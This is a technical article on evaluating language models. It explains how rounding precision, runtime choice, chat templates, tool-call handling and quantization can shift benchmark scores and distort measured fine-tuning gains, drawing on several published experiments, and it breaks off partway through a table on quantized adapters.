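A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues show the point at which two greedy runs of the same model diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Each run took its most probable token, so from then on the model was continuing two different texts, and even exact arithmetic after that point would not have made them match again.

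Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, studied such near-ties by running the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. TinyLlama-1.1B produced different texts in the two formats on 59 of 100 GSM8K questions. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at the step Du and colleagues examined. The rounding error from earlier layers was about the same whether or not the texts diverged, so divergence depended on how close the top two tokens' scores were.

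Batch size, the number of questions a runtime processes together, can also tip a near-tie because it affects how the runtime divides up the arithmetic. With many requests at once, each processor core can handle whole sums, but with only a few, the runtime may split a single sum between several cores and add the parts afterwards. Repeating the same multiplication gives exactly the same digits, as Thinking Machines demonstrate with a thousand repetitions. On a shared server, however, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which the evaluator can't see.

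Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times through a large Qwen3 model with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a scorer would have marked them the same.

### How much rounding alone moves a score

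Many outputs get the same score even when their text changes. Du and colleagues found that the text differed for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, its BF16 and FP16 outputs were identical for only 26.2 percent of the problems, but both programs passed or both failed the tests for 97.6 percent.

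On 100 GSM8K questions, switching the same model between BF16 and FP16 changed whether 19 of its answers were correct. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the model scored 27 percent in BF16 and 28 percent in FP16. Du and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B with its chat template. It scored 66 percent, and only 2 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong. The two models differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether the template, the higher accuracy or something else made Llama more stable.

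These rates give a rough estimate of how far rounding could move a score on all 1,319 GSM8K questions. At 19 percent, about 251 verdicts would change. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, and independent of the rest, the net change would typically be about √251, or 16 questions, which is 1.2 points. At 2 percent, it would be about 0.4 points. A fine-tuning gain is the difference between two scores, so if both moved independently at the higher rate, the gain would typically move by about 1.7 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA, the higher rate would typically move a single score by about 3 points. The largest GPQA shift that Pape and colleagues got from changing prefix caching, CUDA graphs or tie-breaking alone was similar, at 3.54 points.

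Yuan and colleagues measured this spread by running four models in vLLM with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, then calculating the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points in BF16. On AIME'24, a maths competition with 30 problems, it reached 9.15 points for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. One AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems.

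The same experiment suggests that training can change how sensitive a model is to rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but DeepSeek trained its version to reason at length. In BF16, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 4.60 points on AIME and 1.59 on MATH500, compared with 1.92 and 0.94 for the instruction-tuned model. Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens per answer and the others 2,048. Longer answers have more near-ties, so a model fine-tuned to reason at length will tend to have a less stable score than its baseline.

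Higher precision removes most of this variation. For the DeepSeek Qwen model on MATH500, more than 90 percent of answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent.

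Thinking Machines rewrote vLLM's operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers to a prompt about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the original.

Fixing the order of addition makes a score repeatable, but that order still determines how each near-tie is resolved. A fine-tuned model could get a question or two right on every run only because of that order. Averaging over sampled answers is a better remedy. For the DeepSeek Qwen model on AIME in BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.72 points with 16 sampled answers per problem and 0.37 with 64.

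### Did the runtime change which model came first?

The results from Pape and colleagues are fairly reassuring for someone who only wants to know which of several models is best. For each benchmark, they compared the ranking of the five models in each alternative runtime with the ranking in Transformers. The ranking was the same in 19 of the 20 combinations of runtime and benchmark. It stayed the same even for Ollama's GSM8K results, because the two models that lost many points were already in the last two places.

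The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy. In Transformers, Qwen3 4B scored 35.86 percent (71 correct answers) and the DeepSeek model scored 33.33 percent (66). In LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model was ahead, with 35.86 percent (71) to Qwen3 4B's 35.35 percent (70). With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so neither result is good evidence that one model is better at answering science questions than the other.

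Tie-breaking was enough to cause this reversal. When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to choose between equal scores the way PyTorch does, the DeepSeek model fell to 32.32 percent and Qwen3 4B to 34.85 percent, which put Qwen3 4B ahead again by five questions.

These results are less reassuring for someone measuring a fine-tuning gain. Pape and colleagues point out that a stable order is unsurprising when the gaps between models are large. A baseline and its fine-tuned version are often only a few points apart, so their order could reverse, as it did for the pair that changed places on GPQA. A gain can also change greatly in size without changing sign, as Llama's lead over the DeepSeek model did.

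No runtime is the most accurate for every model and benchmark, so evaluators also can't avoid the problem by choosing the best one. Transformers had the best average rank in this experiment but had the sole highest score in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Four different runtimes each had the best average rank for at least one model. A developer who tried all six runtimes and reported the highest score would be choosing partly on noise.

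### Models with about one billion parameters

Masoudian and colleagues tested smaller models and varied the decoding settings as well as the runtime. They used unquantized, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They ran each one directly in Transformers, through the Transformers pipeline (a convenience layer over the same code), through LangChain (a toolkit that adds another layer on top), in vLLM and in Ollama. They used four benchmarks of factual knowledge and two of social bias, each with four groups of decoding settings, for a total of 360 combinations.

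The table shows how far scores moved on average, under greedy decoding, compared with using Transformers directly. The averages cover 14 measures, which Masoudian and colleagues converted to a common scale, shown here from 0 to 100.

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

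Each runtime's effect on the score depended on the model. vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. LangChain barely affected Gemma but moved Llama's score by almost five points, even though it used the same weights and underlying code as the reference. Masoudian and colleagues attribute that difference to how LangChain handles the prompt. They couldn't identify the cause for Ollama, which loads a converted copy of the weights and handles templates and tokenization in its own way.

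The paper attributes Qwen's 2.5-point shift in vLLM to rounding, but a repetition penalty is at least as likely a cause. According to the paper's list of defaults, Transformers applies a penalty of 1.1 to Qwen and none to Llama or Gemma, while vLLM applies none to any of them. Its settings for greedy decoding fix the temperature, the seed and the length limit but don't mention the penalty. If each runtime kept its default, Qwen would be the only model decoded differently by the two runtimes, and it is the only one with a sizeable shift.

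Individual answers changed more than the average scores did. Across all the decoding settings, the share of questions that only one of the two runs got right reached 48 percent for Llama on StereoSet, one of the bias benchmarks, but never exceeded 13 percent for Gemma.

Masoudian and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation between runtimes comes from the software itself. For each model and benchmark they calculated the variance of the scores across the five runtimes, and then averaged the results. They started with greedy decoding and introduced other sources of variation one at a time:

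- With greedy decoding the variance was 0.00074.
- With sampling, and the same sampling settings everywhere, it was 0.00112.
- With each runtime's default sampling settings but a common length limit of 256 tokens, it was 0.00118.
- With each runtime's default length limit as well, it was 0.00190.

The first figure is 39 percent of the last, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39 percent of the variance to the runtime and 61 percent to sampling and default settings. Most of the 61 percent comes from the final step, where the default length limits add 0.00072, or 38 percent of the total. These limits ranged from 16 tokens in vLLM to none in Ollama, so an evaluator could remove this part of the variance by setting the same limit in every runtime.

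Masoudian and colleagues caution that the shares are sequential contributions, not an exact causal split. Runtime and settings can interact, and introducing the sources in a different order could change the percentages. The list of defaults may also be incomplete, because calling Transformers directly and using its pipeline have the same listed defaults, yet their results differed significantly in 19 of 33 comparisons with all defaults in place. With matched sampling settings, they differed in only 2. The 39 percent is also an average over models that behaved very differently, so it doesn't predict the runtime's share of a score difference in another model.

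### A 33-point improvement that shrank to 3

Unlike these two experiments, *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the same improvement in several runtimes, although the improvement came from worked examples in the prompt and not from fine-tuning. The study tested runtimes on an Apple computer with an M5 Pro chip and used vLLM on an Nvidia A100 as the reference. Qwen3-0.6B sorted 1,146 reports of supply-chain incidents into eight categories, first without examples and then with five. The score is weighted F1, which combines how many items the model correctly assigns to each category with how many it assigns there by mistake.

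| Qwen3-0.6B, weighted F1 × 100 | No examples | Five examples | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on the A100 (reference) | 40.94 | 73.64 | +32.70 |
| llama.cpp | 40.33 | 73.77 | +33.44 |
| vllm-mlx | 35.92 | 71.83 | +35.91 |
| Ollama | 41.73 | 44.62 | +2.89 |

Every row compares the same model in the same runtime before and after. The gain is 29.8 points smaller in Ollama than in the reference. An evaluator who used only Ollama would conclude that the examples hardly help this model.

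Zhang and colleagues suspect that Ollama's chat template mishandles prompts with several examples, but they didn't isolate the cause. Ollama builds on llama.cpp, which shows the full improvement, so the fault probably lies in something Ollama adds, such as the template. A few months earlier, they had found and fixed a different template fault in Ollama. When they imported the model as a bare file, Ollama left out the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and the scorer couldn't read about 92 percent of the answers.

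This is one classification task, and Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate how much the scores vary between runs. But six of the eight Apple runtimes that completed the test stayed within about 1.5 points of the reference in both conditions, so a gap of almost 30 points is very unlikely to be noise. The other exception, vllm-mlx, scored 5 points below the reference without examples but still showed the full improvement, so a runtime can give a wrong baseline score and still give a reasonable estimate of the gain.

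The opposite happened in Ollama. Without examples, the score was within 0.8 points of the reference, so an evaluator who checked the runtime only on the baseline would have found nothing wrong.

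## Why does a chat template affect the baseline and the fine-tuned model differently?

A chat template determines which tokens surround the user's words. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the sequences that several model families receive when a user sends the same one-line request for a news story. The table describes two of these sequences, with the parts of each in the order the model reads them.

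| Part of the sequence | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | Nothing | BOS token |
| System message | A marker that opens a turn, the word "system", "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." and a marker that ends the turn | None |
| Start of the user's turn | The turn-opening marker and the word "user" | A marker that opens an instruction |
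| The request | Identical | Identical |
| End of the user's turn | The turn-ending marker and a line break | A marker that closes the instruction |
| Start of the reply | The turn-opening marker and the word "assistant" | Nothing more |

Qwen's and Mistral's chat templates turn the same request into different prompts. Qwen's adds a system message that the user didn't write, while Mistral's has no system turn and doesn't name the assistant.

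Some templates also fix how the reply begins. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, ends with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so the reply starts inside that block. Qwen 3 models also reason between an opening and a closing marker. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises lm-evaluation-harness because its chat version of the MMLU-Pro benchmark starts the assistant's turn with "Let's think step by step", outside the markers where Qwen 3 learned to reason.

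Start and end tokens also affect the score. If a runtime stops on a different end-of-turn token from the one the model learned, the model keeps writing, and the scorer may extract the answer from the extra text. An extra BOS token lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by about eight points in Ollama, and a missing one can be worse. According to *Ambient LLMs* (2026), a Llama model trained with a BOS token on every document produces degenerate output without it.

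### What a model learns from one format

Suppose x is a question, y is a good answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and T is the template used in training. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | T(x), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. This raises the probability of a good answer after the exact sequence T(x). The formula doesn't include any other format T′, so the model will do better after T′(x) only if what it learned carries over. The baseline hasn't had this training and may handle T′ as well as T, or better. Changing the format can therefore cost the fine-tuned model its gain and leave the baseline unharmed.

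In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a fine-tuning gain carries over from one prompt format to another. Their main subject was safety, but they also scored every model on GSM8K. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K's training questions in five formats, using three seeds for each, and tested every resulting model in all five. The formats include Alpaca, which comes from an instruction dataset, and chat formats that use Llama 2's own instruction markers.

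| Format at test time | Baseline | Trained in the same format | Trained in Alpaca text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15.31% | 32.98% | 6.06% |
| Alpaca text | 9.10% | 33.99% | 33.99% |
| Llama chat | 20.32% | 33.39% | 21.31% |
| Alpaca text inside Llama chat | 20.62% | 33.08% | 32.22% |
| Llama chat with a safety prompt | 6.52% | 33.51% | 23.98% |

When Lyu and colleagues tested both models in the Alpaca format used for training, the fine-tuned model scored 24.89 points above the baseline, but when they tested both in plain text, it scored 9.25 points below. Each comparison used the same format for both models, so the sign changed because the effect of fine-tuning depended on the test format, an interaction of −34.14 points. The standard deviation across the three training runs was less than a point in either format, so the reversal isn't an accident of one run.

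The model could still do arithmetic, since it scored 33.99 percent in the format it was trained on. The scores don't show whether it reasoned worse in plain text or wrote its answers in a form that the exact-match scorer missed.

Of the 20 combinations in which the training and test formats differed, 17 still produced a gain. All three losses came from models trained in one of the two Alpaca formats. A different test format can also increase the gain. The model trained in plain Llama chat gained 13.07 points when tested in that format, but 23.48 points when Lyu and colleagues added the safety prompt. The gain grew because the fine-tuned model's score fell only from 33.39 to 30.00 percent, while the baseline's fell from 20.32 to 6.52 percent.

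Differences in the baseline score also account for most of the variation in gains when training and testing use the same format. All five fine-tuned models scored between 32.98 and 33.99 percent, but their gains ranged from 12.46 to 26.99 points. A developer could double the reported gain by choosing a format in which the baseline does badly.

### The same model with and without its template

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a broad set of instructions in chat format, then scored it once with the chat template and once with only the task.

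| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.23% | 25.61% | 54.12% |
| After training, with the template | 39.35% | 16.46% | 48.70% |
| After training, without the template | 23.88% | 30.48% | 48.80% |

With the template, training appears to have raised the model's maths score by 13 points and lowered its programming score by 9. Without the template, the fine-tuned model solved 31 fewer of the 1,319 maths questions than the untrained model and eight more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, but either difference could be noise. Whether the template is used makes a much larger difference to the fine-tuned model's results, at 204 maths questions and 23 programming problems. Yun and colleagues don't specify the format they used for the untrained model, so some of the comparisons with it may be between one score obtained with the template and one obtained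 without.

They suggest that programming tasks already have so much structure that a template only adds noise. The explanation may be simpler. HumanEval gives the model the beginning of a Python function and runs whatever it adds, so a chat-style reply that opens with a sentence of explanation would fail even if the code after it were correct.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. The evaluation compared the probabilities of the listed options, so the model didn't have to write an answer.

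A model can score well on maths without chat formatting. Yun and colleagues trained another copy of the model on plain instructions, and it scored 43.59 percent on GSM8K without a template. The model trained in chat format scored about 20 points lower on the same bare prompts, which suggests that the mismatch between its training and test formats lowered its score.

Changing only the instructions can have a similar effect. *Augur* (2026), a paper on predicting how the public will react to product and policy decisions, compared Qwen3-32B with a LoRA fine-tuned version and a smaller fine-tuned model on 11 test cases. With the finished application's prompt, which was also used in training, the fine-tuned 32B model was the best of the three, with eight correct answers (73 percent). With a generic prompt it was the worst, with none correct, because it recommended actions that weren't on the permitted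 list, such as delaying a release. With so few cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In other experiments, fine-tuning made models less sensitive to the prompt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used one prompt format to train 12 models to draw random numbers from a specified distribution, then tested them on four versions of that format. Every fine-tuned model's worst result was better than its baseline's best, and its results varied less. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), models did much worse before fine-tuning when the labels changed from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad". After fine-tuning on the standard prompt, they stayed accurate in all three formats tested.

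The experiments in these two papers used simple tasks and changed the wording of the prompt without removing the markers that separate one speaker from another. They still show that a model trained in one format can do well in others, so a developer has to test whether a particular gain persists when the format changes.

### A baseline in an unfamiliar format

A pretrained baseline has learned to continue text and may never have seen a chat template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gave base models 500 maths questions with and without a template, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question when no template was used.

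Liu and colleagues then scored two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five maths benchmarks, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The larger model lost 11.7 points with the template made for its own family and failed almost every question with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question without a template the familiar format. They couldn't inspect the data to confirm this.

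The measured gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the template used for the baseline. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the Qwen-Math template to train the 7B model into Oat-Zero-7B, which averaged 51.4 percent. That is 24.9 points above the baseline with the same template, but only 13.2 points above the baseline with no template. Removing the template would therefore have improved the untrained model by almost half of the larger gain. For the 1.5B model, the gain falls from 17.9 to 9.0 points when the baseline has no template.

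For another descendant of the 7B model, the baseline's template determines whether the comparison shows a gain or a loss under the 3,000-token limit. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the long-reasoning model that lost the most on GSM8K in Ollama, averaged 28.5 percent under that limit. This is 2.0 points above the baseline with the Qwen-Math template and 9.7 points below the baseline without a template. The short limit is partly responsible, because the same model reached 54.7 percent with 8,000 tokens.

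Another experiment shows more directly how the baseline's format inflates a gain. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately with the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached about 40 percent. They had started at 7.9, 24.2 and 33.1 percent, so their gains were roughly 32, 16 and 7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys an ability the model already had, and that training then rebuilds it.

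All three gains are real within their own format. A user who has to use the R1 template benefits from the full 32 points. But most of that gain isn't new mathematical ability, because the baseline model could already solve many of the problems in another format.

### The native template isn't always the best one

For instruction-following, an evaluator can often avoid the problem by always using the template that comes with the model. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) tested seven chat models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. Applying the template improved the scores. The article reports the largest boost, 39 percent, for Zephyr-7B, the weakest of the seven.

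In other cases the native template lowers the score:

- *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared six models on 200 maths questions, with one worked example in the prompt. All six were less accurate with the template.
- *CaLLM* (2026), a paper on adapting a model to a series of tasks, ran an untrained Gemma 3 on a collection of eight. The model averaged 0.31 in Alpaca format and 0.21 in its native chat format. On a collection of 19 other tasks, the two formats were about equal.

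*CaLLM* kept Alpaca as the main format for its baseline because that made the comparison more conservative. With Gemma's own template, the baseline on the eight tasks would have been a third lower, so any improvement over it would have been correspondingly larger. Whether two models should share one format or each use its best depends on the purpose of the comparison.

### When the scorer looks for the letter in the wrong place

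Chat templates can also break the scoring of multiple-choice questions. Verma tested a model, identified in the records as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four setups, all with the same weights.

| Prompt | How the answer was scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Letter extracted from the written answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five worked examples | Letter extracted from the written answer | 75.2% |
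| Raw text, five worked examples | Probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Probabilities of the letters at the first position of the reply | 21.1% |

The last result is 56.1 points below the best and no better than guessing. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is C, and the model is about to reply "The answer is C." At the first position, it gives "The" a probability of 0.90, A 0.004, C 0.002, and B and D 0.001 each. The program ignores "The", compares the four letters and records A. The letters' probabilities mostly reflect how likely each one is to begin a reply, so they are a poor measure of whether the model can answer the question. A reasoning model may begin with a thinking marker instead, which would have the same effect.

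The other three setups avoid this mismatch. Extracting the letter from a written answer works wherever the letter appears, as long as the extraction rule can find it. Raw text with worked examples can end right where a letter belongs, so the model puts most of its probability on the letters. All three setups therefore measure roughly the same knowledge, and their scores differ by only two points, or 20 of the 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so that difference may be mostly noise.

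The size of the error depends on the model. Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and letter probabilities with a chat template, and found a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but Verma suggests three possibilities: where the answer appears in each template, how each tokenizer encodes the letters, and differences in training after pretraining.

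None of these models is a fine-tuned version of another, so the experiment doesn't measure how a chat template changes a fine-tuning gain. But fine-tuning can easily change how a model starts its replies. Suppose a baseline usually begins with the answer letter, and training teaches it to explain its reasoning first. Letter scoring with a chat template could then show a large loss even if the fine-tuned model chose the correct answer more often.

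### How a template gets lost in conversion

Even a developer who chooses the right template may end up using another one. Hugging Face models usually store their template in Jinja, a small programming language for producing text, and a GGUF file can carry a copy of it. Ollama uses Go's template language instead, so when a model moves between the two systems, some software has to translate the template or find a replacement.

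In a 2026 Hugging Face forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user who had noticed many models behaving oddly in Ollama describes investigating a quantized copy of Gemma 4 26B. The GGUF file still contained Google's long Jinja template, but when Ollama downloaded the model from Hugging Face, it also received a separate Go template of only 159 bytes. The user found the same problem in files from several people who publish quantized models.

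The short template handles an optional system message, the user's message and the start of the reply. It has no instructions for tools, images or the switch that turns on Gemma's reasoning. It also includes the BOS token only when there is a system message. Otherwise, the model receives the token only if the runtime adds it.

One commenter in the thread, citing Hugging Face's documentation, explains that the site normally looks at the Jinja template and selects a matching one from a set of common Go templates. The commenter concludes that this step probably lost the details, and that the people who quantized the model weren't at fault. This is plausible, but nobody in the thread confirmed it or measured the effect on a benchmark.

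The version of Gemma 4 in Ollama's own library didn't seem to have this problem. Ollama formats that version's prompts with code written specifically for Gemma 4. A developer might download the baseline from Ollama's library, fine-tune Gemma 4 elsewhere, publish the result as a GGUF file on Hugging Face and load it into Ollama from there. Both models would run in the same version of Ollama with the same settings, but the measured gain could be distorted because they could receive different prompts, with the faulty template affecting only the fine-tuned model.

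### Tool calls that never reached the model

Templates matter more when a model uses tools. A tool call is a structured request, such as one to open a particular file, which the surrounding program carries out. The program sends the server a list of available tools. The server uses the chat template to write that list into the prompt, and later converts the model's text into a structured call. If the template has no place for tools, the result depends on how the server handles the program's request.

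In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) ran nine small local models through a coding task that required several tool calls. Ollama 0.30.8 checked a setting in each model's template and rejected every request for Phi-3-mini and two Gemma 3 models. The evaluation program retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as though the model had written it. A simple analysis of the saved conversations would have given these models a valid tool-call rate of 0 percent, although they had never run.

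The same quantized weights ran in llama.cpp, which accepted the request. With default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models tested there, regardless of their templates, while SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text. A score of 0 percent could therefore come from the server's policy, a missing setting or the model itself.

Tang and Zheng then compared three ways of presenting the tools to the models. The native method uses only the server's tool channel. The combined method adds written instructions that list the tools and give the format of a call. The text method uses only the written instructions. The table gives the share of the model's turns that contained a valid call, averaged over eight task instances.

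| Model | Native | Combined | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini | Rejected | Not possible | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Rejected | Not possible | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270m | Rejected | Not possible | 38% |

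Every model can use the text method, but it can still put some at a disadvantage. All five Qwen models did better with it than with the native method, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 82 percent with the combined method to 44 percent with text alone. Tang and Zheng explain that Llama-3.2 has real support for native tool calls, which the text method discards. Llama is 37 points ahead of the Qwen model of the same size with the native method, level with it with the combined method, and 40 points behind with text alone.

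These percentages are rough because some models produced as few as 8 turns in total, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the weakest models span 50 points or more. The Gemma-3-4B result excludes the half of its turns in which it gave no response. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B's score depended on the averaging method. It was 34 percent when each task instance counted equally but 85 percent when each turn did, because one run repeated valid calls for 41 turns. The results also varied by task, although the rejections recurred on every task. With the text method, Llama made valid calls in 12 percent of turns on a second task but on all six HumanEval problems tested.

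When Tang and Zheng allowed the models to generate only valid calls, all nine succeeded in all eight single-step trials. But in a full task, the weaker models could no longer stop. Tang and Zheng ended one run of the smallest Qwen model after 869 turns.

The experiment did not compare a baseline with a fine-tuned model, but the conversion fault in the Gemma 4 thread suggests how such a comparison could go wrong. If a fine-tuned model were loaded into Ollama with a short, general template, all its tool requests might be rejected while the official baseline ran normally. Unless the evaluation program recorded rejections separately, fine-tuning would appear to have destroyed the model's ability to use tools.

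## Can quantization hide or remove what fine-tuning changed?

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, often by less than the distance between two neighbouring levels of a 4-bit format. Rounding can erase such a change, depending on where the weight lay between those levels before training.

Suppose the quantization levels are 0.1 apart. If training moves a weight from 0.27 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. If it moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the old value rounds to 0.3 and the new one to 0.4, so a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1.

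When the original weights are spread evenly between the levels, these errors balance out. A change of 0.02 pushes about one weight in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights moves five times as far as training moved it. The average change is still 0.02, so quantization preserves the effect of training but adds noise.

The balance fails when the original weights lie on the levels, as they do in an already quantized model. A weight of exactly 0.30 is 0.05 from the nearest boundary, so any smaller change rounds back to 0.30. If every weight's change is that small, quantization returns the untrained model.

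Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss in DeepSeek-V3, a model with hundreds of billions of weights, in *DAQ*. They trained it on a small set of dialogues with a distinctive style and scored the style from 0 to 2. The score rose from 0.215 to 1.709, then fell to 1.081 when they used a standard method to round the trained model to FP8, an 8-bit format. A separate score for general ability didn't fall (1.438 before rounding and 1.491 after), so a broad benchmark would not have shown the loss.

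Rounding the weights more accurately erased more of the fine-tuning gain. When Yu and colleagues searched for the scales that brought the rounded weights closest to the fine-tuned ones, the style score fell as low as 0.260, almost to its level before fine-tuning. DeepSeek had released the original weights in FP8, so the search may have recovered the original rounding levels. Scales chosen to preserve the direction in which fine-tuning changed each weight restored the score to as much as 1.761.

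### Block scales and the common formats

Each block of weights has its own scale, so the distance between quantization levels varies across a model and is smaller in blocks of small weights.

**NF4** typically uses blocks of 64 weights and multiplies 16 fixed levels by the largest absolute weight in the block. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. If the largest weight in a block is 0.10, the steps near zero are about 0.008 and the outermost ones about 0.03. If training increases that weight to 0.11, all the levels scale up by 10 percent, and the other 63 weights may round differently even if training didn't change them.

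**LLM.int8()**, which rounds activations as well as weights, keeps a few activation dimensions with unusually large values in 16 bits.

**Q4_K_M** divides the weights into blocks of 32, each with a scale and an offset, and stores some of the more sensitive matrices at about 6 bits, so the average is above four bits per weight. In *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon*, Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues (2026) report that it reduced a 16-bit model from 17,463 to 5,362 MB, which works out to about 4.9 bits per weight.

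Some publishers now release models directly in 4 bits, in the NVFP4 or MXFP4 format. Both use the levels 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. NVFP4 has a scale for every 16 weights, while MXFP4 has one for every 32 and allows only powers of two as scales.

The default precision depends on the tool. Transformers leaves a 16-bit checkpoint unquantized unless the developer asks for quantization. Its 8-bit bitsandbytes option uses LLM.int8(), and its 4-bit option uses FP4 unless the developer selects NF4. Ollama usually downloads a Q4_K_M version when the user gives only a model's name, and llama.cpp looks for a Q4_K_M file first when it fetches a model from Hugging Face. Someone who runs the same model in Transformers and Ollama is therefore often comparing a 16-bit version with one that uses about five bits per weight.

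### One adapter, three models

Let W be a baseline's original 16-bit weights, Q(W) the same weights after rounding to NF4, and D the change that an adapter adds after QLoRA training on Q(W). A developer can then use the adapter in three ways:

- Run the adapter on the NF4 baseline. The weights are Q(W) + D, as they were during training.
- Merge the adapter into the original BF16 weights. The weights are W + D, which differ from the trained model by the rounding error W − Q(W).
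- Merge the adapter and quantize the result again. The whole model is back in 4 bits, and some or all of D may be lost.

An adapter depends on the quantized base model it was trained with. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that QLoRA training adapts the model to the new data and also compensates for the base model's rounding error. That error differs between quantized formats, so *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) recommends training a separate adapter for each quantized version. In *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025), one adapter shared between versions of RoBERTa-Large at 2.5 to 4 bits was much less accurate than adapters trained for each version.

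Merging into the BF16 weights leaves the adapter correcting an error those weights don't have. This doesn't necessarily do harm. In the Tetun medical test, the merged BF16 model scored about seven points higher than the same adapter on the NF4 baseline. To get a 16-bit copy of the model that was actually trained, a developer can convert the NF4 weights back to 16-bit, which keeps their rounded values, and merge the adapter into those. Hugging Face's documentation for one of its training tools recommends this, according to a quotation in the forum thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*.

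Quantizing the merged model again is much riskier. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (Wu, Lin and Yao, 2026) compares the options on GSM8K for three small models, with fine-tuned scores averaged over three training runs.

| GSM8K accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 37.45% | 36.32% | 56.94% |
| 16-bit baseline with its own adapter | 39.65% | 38.93% | 67.10% |
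| 4-bit baseline | 27.14% | 25.85% | 49.13% |
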